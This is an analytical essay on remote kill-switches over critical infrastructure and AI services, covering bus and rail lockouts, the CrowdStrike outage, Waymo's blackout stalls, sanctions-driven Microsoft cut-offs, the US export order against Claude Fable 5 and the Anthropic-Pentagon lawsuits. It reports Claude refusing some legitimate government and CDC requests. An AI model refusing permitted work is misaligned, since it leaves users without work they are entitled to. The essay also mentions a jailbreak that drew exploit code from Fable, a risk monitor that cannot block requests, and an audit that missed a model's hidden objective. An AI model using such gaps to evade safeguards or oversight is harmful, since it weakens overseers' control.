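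Adding a safeguard was fairly easy because all outside access to the bus's critical functions runs through one connection. Ruter can put a firewall there and hold back updates until its staff have reviewed them. Removing the SIM card cuts the connection and leaves the bus under local control, much as the owner of a solar inverter can disconnect it from its manufacturer. The VDL bus had no such connection and could not receive updates over the air. Ruter is writing stricter security requirements into future contracts and wants national rules in place before the next generation of buses arrives with more closely integrated systems.

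Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 262 Yutong buses and started its own review after Ruter published its results. The Danish civil protection agency told Movia that it knew of no case in which anyone had switched off an electric bus remotely, but warned that internet-connected parts could be a weakness. Norway and Denmark had a warning before anything went wrong because a customer had looked for the problem, whereas the workshop in Poland started looking only after the trains had stopped.

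### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. To keep up with fast-spreading new attacks, CrowdStrike can send new detection rules to customers' machines within minutes. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty file. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. Falcon uses machine learning to recognise attacks, but the fault was an ordinary programming error.

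Going by TechFinitive's times, the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1% of those in use, according to Microsoft figures reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). Airlines around the world cancelled 5,078 flights that day, or 4.6% of those scheduled (GlyphSignal, *2024 CrowdStrike related IT outages*). The planes could fly, but the airlines' computers could not check in passengers or track crews.

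Withdrawing the file did little for machines that already had it, because they crashed on each restart before they could download a correction. Staff often had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand. Most airlines recovered within a few days. Delta took longer and cancelled more than 4,600 flights from Friday to Sunday, ASIS International reports. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* reports that Delta later sued CrowdStrike over a loss the airline put at about $500 million.

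The damage was accidental, but customers had deliberately let CrowdStrike change their computers at any hour without asking, because waiting for approval would leave them open to attack. Most of them probably never thought of it as a company that could ground aircraft.

### Driverless cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran a large fleet of robotaxis in the city, and many of them stopped in the road. This is the only transport failure in this section in which AI was driving.

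A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe, as the company explained in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said its cars got through 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited where they were. Mobile networks also failed in parts of the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching the staff.

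A blackout could quickly leave a driverless-car company with too few people to answer its cars' requests for help. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and that each answer takes one minute. Nine people can keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, the company immediately needs 100 people.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. That figure may count stops rather than cars, because *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of just over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area nine months later, after the fleet had grown. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power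 Outage* (Mexico Business News) reports that Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

Human approval, usually added to make AI safer, was the bottleneck here. Waymo planned to rely on it less, in part by releasing an update that would let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). More automation was also the proposed remedy for slow human decisions after the Iberian blackout.

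### Customers and public decisions

Newag came closest to influencing a public decision. Koleje Dolnośląskie belongs to the regional government, so its choice of a workshop was a small public decision. If Newag installed the locks deliberately, it punished the railway for choosing a competitor. The locks could also have discouraged other railways from using independent workshops after they saw a neighbour's trains fail. But Newag gained no say over fares or routes, and its control of Lower Silesia's trains lasted only until three outsiders had read the code.

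Yutong seems to have gained nothing from its access, and its customers imposed new restrictions because of that access. CrowdStrike sent an executive to Congress to apologise.

San Francisco had less power over Waymo than the company's state regulators did. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised to the city's supervisors, but its representatives declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have more. The supervisors could not threaten to withdraw Waymo's permits, because California's state agencies issue them. It would have been unwise for Waymo to treat those agencies the same way. In October 2023 the state's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise never reopened its robotaxi service.

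### From 4,000 cars to 20,000

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aimed for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) calculates from state data that Waymo's cars gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September. That is about 24 rides a day per car, based on Herger's fleet figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles. At the same rate, 20,000 cars would give some 480,000 rides a day nationwide, while New York's subway alone carries about eight times as many people on a weekday.

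If Waymo withdrew even that larger fleet, most passengers could take a bus or another taxi, so the company would have little bargaining power. It would have more if cities cut bus routes because robotaxis were cheaper, or if hospitals came to rely on robotaxis to bring in patients and staff, and more still if fewer people learned to drive.

Blocking roads takes far fewer cars than replacing public transport. If San Francisco's fleet were five times as large and the same share of cars got stuck, crews would have more than 300 to retrieve. This could happen after an earthquake, when those crews would be needed elsewhere. Someone who controlled the fleet's software could also block streets deliberately and choose which ones, without having to win over thousands of workers, as the air traffic controllers' leaders had to in 1981. A company would have little reason to do this in its home country,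 but an intruder or a hostile foreign government might.

Since July 2026, California law has let emergency officials order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes. The officials have the legal right to move the cars but depend on the company's systems and staff to do it. During the December blackout, Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to the city.

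## Services cut off by order: Microsoft's customers in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Governments can also use companies' controls against customers in other countries, who did not elect them. This happened to two Microsoft customers in 2025 and, in June 2026, to everyone who used Anthropic's newest models.

### An Indian refiner and a court in The Hague

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. Nayara's refinery accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the company supplies more than 6,000 petrol stations. Four days later its staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts.

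Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted without notice and on its own reading of European sanctions, although neither Indian nor American law required a suspension and Nayara had paid for its licences in full. Microsoft restored the accounts by 30 July, and Nayara dropped the suit. Microsoft said it was committed to its Indian customers and was in talks with the EU about continuing service. No judge ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the accounts.

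The refinery kept running, and staff moved their email to an Indian provider within days. Nayara had to cut production that summer, but mainly because shipowners and buyers were avoiding it. Losing office software for eight days did much less harm.

The EU can punish Microsoft, even though it is not the company's home government, because Microsoft has subsidiaries, data centres and millions of customers in Europe. India has similar power over the company, which may be why service returned so soon after the lawsuit. A big international company can therefore face conflicting demands from several governments, and a customer's best protection may be a government whose market the company does not want to lose.

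In the second case, President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected after a process in which it had stayed in contact with the court.

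These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft could disconnect one official and go on serving everyone else. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court closed the account, but American sanctions caused the closure either way. The court did not withdraw the warrant in the months that followed, but later that year it decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

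Microsoft had tried to reassure Europeans shortly before the news about Khan. It pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service in Europe, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. But a lawsuit can take months, and the customer has no service during that time unless a judge blocks the order.

### Three days on the market

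On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that checked each exchange and blocked requests that might help someone break into computers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations, which could use it to find weaknesses in their own software.

At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States.

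The order took effect immediately. In a House of Lords debate four days later, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer put the notice at less than 90 minutes, but Anthropic has not confirmed that figure. The company had some informal warning, but its customers had none. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials had already asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

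The order defined foreigners by nationality, so it covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. A cloud service may know only where a customer logs in and who pays the bill. As Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers who reached them through other companies' cloud platforms.

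This put more political pressure on the government, because American businesses lost the models along with everyone else and complained. SC Media UK reports that Fable came back with a system for verifying nationality, although Anthropic's announcement of its return doesn't mention one. With such a system, a future order could cut off foreigners but not Americans, and the government would hear fewer complaints from its own voters.

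### The flaw and the law

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

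Anthropic said the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it had compared, so others can check its claim. The government published much less. On the public evidence, Anthropic's technical case is stronger. But officials may have had other reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymously sourced reports that officials feared a group linked to China would use the flaw to reach Mythos.

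The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Washington had applied export controls to AI chips and, briefly, to model weights, but someone who rents a model never receives its weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of American software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think the department already had this power.

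Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion, an American legal technology company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued. Anthropic had good reasons to avoid a fight, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already suing the government over its dispute with the Pentagon. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Commerce Department's formal authority over the models was doubtful, but it had real authority because Anthropic obeyed.

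### Who got the models back first

After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fable remained unavailable. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick's letter of 26 June also exempted the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic.

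The government had at first only stopped a service, but now it was choosing who could use it. An American electricity company on the approved list could use Mythos 5 to search its software for weaknesses, while a Canadian one could not, even if both ran the same software and faced the same hackers. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

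Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day, after about 18 days. He said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list went further:

- Government testers would get early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
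- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Some of its staff and computing power would go to joint research with the government.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter stopped more harmless requests as well.

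Some of this was already under way, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the order gave Anthropic a strong reason to offer more, and other companies noticed. OpenAI, which had received no export order, said on the day of the partial clearance that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, describe OpenAI's decision as a response to pressure from the administration.

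### Whether any public service failed

There seem to be no reports that the shutdown caused a power cut, stopped payments or closed a hospital ward. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes a post by Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, who said hospitals had been piloting the model but did not name any. The article also says that the order shut down government projects around the world, again without naming one. Nadia Kadhim, who runs a European AI research group, told CX Today that hospitals, energy providers and banks were at risk, but she was warning about the future.

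The models were only three days old, so there had hardly been time for anything worse. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker model. Some may have depended on Fable without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, warns about systems that automatically adopt a supplier's latest model. A company with such a system could have been moved to Fable on Tuesday and found its service broken by Friday night.

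Security teams probably suffered the more serious loss. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models to find holes in their software, and technology executives reportedly told the administration that the ban was hampering this work. A two-week delay in fixing a flaw does no visible harm unless an attacker finds the flaw first, so the ban's effect on security is hard to measure. An order covering every Claude model, after hospitals had used them for years, would be far harder to cope with.

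### What allied governments did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to learn from the episode and diversify (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)). Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said America had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was more than willing to use it.

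President Emmanuel Macron was hosting the G7 summit that week. An Associated Press story carried by WOKV reported that he urged Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States, and warned that American companies could lose value if they cut off access like a light switch. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored a compromise that would give European "trusted partners" the most advanced models. France wanted a place on the approved list as well as independence. RUSI says the leaders' meeting with AI executives produced nothing conclusive.

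In Paris the same week, French and German ministers called for European sovereignty in AI, as Davies (2026) reports in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*. France also cited the cut-off when it announced it would replace software from Palantir, an American data company, with a French product. The European Commission had already proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a strategy for open-source software and a law to expand European cloud and AI capacity. The order strengthened the case for these plans, though the Commission began work on them before Fable existed.

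The British government was calmer. Its minister told the Lords that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested both models before release and that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities. She defined sovereignty as leverage, meaning control of some technologies that other countries cannot do without. But early access to models is weak leverage, because the supplier can withdraw it. In September, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had apparently done so.

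### The price of independence

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. These figures are from an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two University of Surrey researchers, discuss the index in *Sovereign by necessity?* and ask what a country other than these two could afford. The table uses their estimates, which they say are very uncertain. The last column is an inference from who makes the parts.

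| What a state buys | Rough cost | What foreign governments could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A published model adapted to a national language | Under $10 million | Later versions of the original model |
| Domestic computers to run existing models for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New chips and later versions of the models |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion | New chips |
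| One model at the frontier in late 2027 | $1–3 billion | New chips, and much of the know-how |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion | New chips |

A country that built one leading model would soon have to build another to keep up. Training costs at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. A country that matched a $500 million training run in 2026 would need about $7 billion to match the leaders again in 2029 at the lower rate, and $21 billion at the higher rate. Growth may slow because electricity and money are running short, but few countries could keep up even at the lower rate.

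Europe plans to spend heavily on AI, but the computing power it plans to add is modest. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, part of it for four or five centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. SpaceX's AI business already has some 550,000 in one complex. Customers also pay up to 40% extra for European alternatives to American cloud services, according to an executive at Capgemini, a French consultancy, in ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

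Lord Tarassenko, who advises Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a national model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. He may well be right, since the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months. But a model built for that sum would be less capable than the leading ones. It would be good enough to sort tax letters, but perhaps not to defend a power grid against attackers with a better model.

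### Owning the data centre

Sceptics reply that data centres do not make a country independent, because the chips and the best models come from other countries. In the think tank's index, about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The think tank concludes that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on American suppliers for something else. The United Arab Emirates has spent about $148 billion on AI since 2024, at home and abroad, and still had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

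The reply is correct about independence but omits the difference in how long a state has to find a replacement. If Washington stopped exporting chips tomorrow, those already in a French data centre would keep working for years, whereas access to a rented model can be cut off the same day. A state that depends on foreign chips therefore has time to negotiate, buy elsewhere or make its existing chips last longer. It has this time only if its own people run the data centre, since an American cloud company could also be ordered to cut off service.

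For the same reason, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. No government can switch off a copy that is already on another country's computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is good enough to be a serious fallback for many kinds of work. But running it properly takes at least 64 specialised chips, and it trailed the leading American models on cybersecurity. When British and American government testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

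CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, considers open models attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is true of copies people already have, but less true of future models. In July the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. A ministry's old copy would still work, but it would slowly become outdated.

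Satellite navigation gives some idea of how far allies will go to avoid this kind of dependence. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe was an American ally but built its own system, Galileo, because it feared a cut-off. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. After an actual service cut-off, even some American companies rushed to sign backup contracts for open-weight models.

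### At home and abroad

For the United States, the Fable case is evidence against the claim that whoever controls AI systems controls the state. Anthropic controlled the model, but it had to stop selling its best product within a week of officials objecting. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the American foreign-policy think tank CFR, concludes that government, not companies, will now decide which models are too dangerous. This evidence is limited because Washington was not relying on Fable to pay pensions or run anything else. It would have been slower to act if shutting down the supplier had also stopped work in its own offices.

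Other countries had to deal with both Anthropic and the American government. Even friendly executives at Anthropic could not have turned Fable back on for France or Canada without breaking American law. Everyone knew whom to lobby, since Lutnick had signed the order, whereas Ukraine did not know who had limited its Starlink links in October.

Washington did not ask allied governments for anything in June, and none is known to have changed a policy to get the models back. If anything, they became more eager to buy elsewhere. The Emirates' chip agreement is a better example of a concession, although they got something they wanted in return. A state whose tax office or hospitals ran on a rented American model would find a demand much harder to refuse.

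## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's limits against the state's authority

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department in June 2026, but in February it had refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The refusal led to two lawsuits, and the court records describe in unusual detail what a developer can do to a model once it runs on a government's own systems. However, Claude was not running a power grid or a payment system.

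### A contract with two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it Top Secret clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

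The terms of use already let the military use Claude for many purposes, including analysing foreign intelligence and attacking other countries' computers. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

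Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for the grave decisions involved in fighting autonomously, much as a manufacturer might say it had never tested a missile in extreme cold. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a political judgment, and an AI company has less claim to special knowledge about it than about its own product's reliability. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

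The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide whether Claude could be used for those purposes if the Pentagon later wanted to.

Things got worse in January, after an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Michael took the remark as a challenge to the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. But defence officials began to ask whether Claude would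 work when they needed it.

### The ultimatum

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and every other agency. Or he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

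Lin considered these threats inconsistent, because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger. They are partly compatible, since an army has most to fear from an essential supplier that might refuse. But the designation implied a risk closer to sabotage than refusal, and it would make no sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army.

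Hegseth never used the Act, so no court decided whether it could override a supplier's terms. Even if it could, it might have achieved less than he hoped. An order could quickly cancel a contract clause, but if Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse a task, the government would have needed the company's engineers to train a new model, and it is hard to make unwilling engineers do that well.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lin wrote in a March ruling, quoted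 in AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, that under this rule a firm whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor. The government later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose the rule.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. One, from 2010, protects sensitive military computer systems from an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person".

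On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they never signed one. In the email, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for only one more change, which was to replace "only as permitted under" the law with "in accordance with" the law in a clause on surveillance. The difference is small but possibly real, because the new wording might allow anything that the law does not forbid, while the old wording seems to require a law that allows it.

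### What Anthropic could still control

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, mainly out of fear that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. If Anthropic could have done that, it would have had the kind of power over American forces that SpaceX has over Ukrainian drones.

Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. Its executives testified that once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or see what the military asks it. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Anthropic had an interest in giving this testimony, but the Pentagon was well placed to contradict it and offered no evidence against it.

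The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions of Claude. By the summer the government's lawyers said that Anthropic's access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Anthropic did keep some control, mostly through the refusals it had trained into Claude. Earlier versions of Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In 2025 Claude also refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to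 fix the problem.

The commercial version also has separate safeguards that detect harmful requests and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each request a risk score. The monitor cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were therefore contractual promises. The military could have broken them without Anthropic finding out, unless Claude itself identified the task as prohibited and refused it.

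The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic would hide something in a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud hosts test each new model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and Lin saw no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. She may be too confident, because in the audit experiment by Marks and colleagues, the team that could only question the model missed its hidden objective. But a rival could hide something in its model just as easily. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so by then its case against Anthropic in particular rested on whether it could trust the company.

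### Two courts and one word

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because the two laws send challenges to different courts. Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and gave her final judgment on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports. On 25 September, the court ruled two to one against Anthropic.

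| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law on military systems | 2018 law on federal purchases |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns sabotage and subversion | No, the law concerns what the supplier does |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refusal of a contract term |
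| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, it could object afterwards |
| Did the Pentagon need to try milder measures? | It had to consider them, and did not show that it had | It could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

The appeals court's ruling depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company that trains its model to refuse tasks manipulates how the model works. He had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but he thought them irrelevant because a defence system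 that relied on Claude might fail to engage at a critical moment and endanger the soldiers who needed it, whatever the company's reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and so should cover only similar ones. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

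Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's reading hardly distinguishes Anthropic from its rivals, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review points out that the ruling might also cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, or one that can send out updates. Almost any company with a remote connection to its product could be covered. The secretary must still find that the risk is significant and that milder measures would not be enough, but the court deferred heavily to the secretary on both points.

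The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, because the two laws use different words. The courts disagree more directly about retaliation. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating after Amodei's latest essays. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. She also relied on what they wrote at the time. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press.

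The refusal alone could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains much less well why the federal housing finance agency also had to drop Claude, or why contractors could not use it for unrelated work. Lin, unlike the D.C. Circuit, had to rule on those wider orders, which may explain part of their disagreement.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that the president had no authority at all to tell agencies to stop using a product.

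### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The government's claim is hard to accept if the ruling covers every company that can update its software.

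The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. The government has also appealed Lin's March order to another appeals court, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

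In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in work for other customers. The boundary is unclear in practice because, for example, a contractor's accounting software might use Claude and indirectly support a defence contract. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

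### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests the department did not already know. These offices could act fast partly because they could still do their work without Claude.

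On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal from all its systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The work was apparently still unfinished on 25 September, when the Associated Press reported that the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. The delay is a poor measure of the technical difficulty, because Lin's order had suspended one of the two designations and officials may have been waiting for the courts.

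The Pentagon already had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed in July 2025 and the same size as Anthropic's. Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced a new deal to supply the Pentagon. In a memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. But trade associations told Lin that some of their members would have to re-engineer products they had built with Claude.

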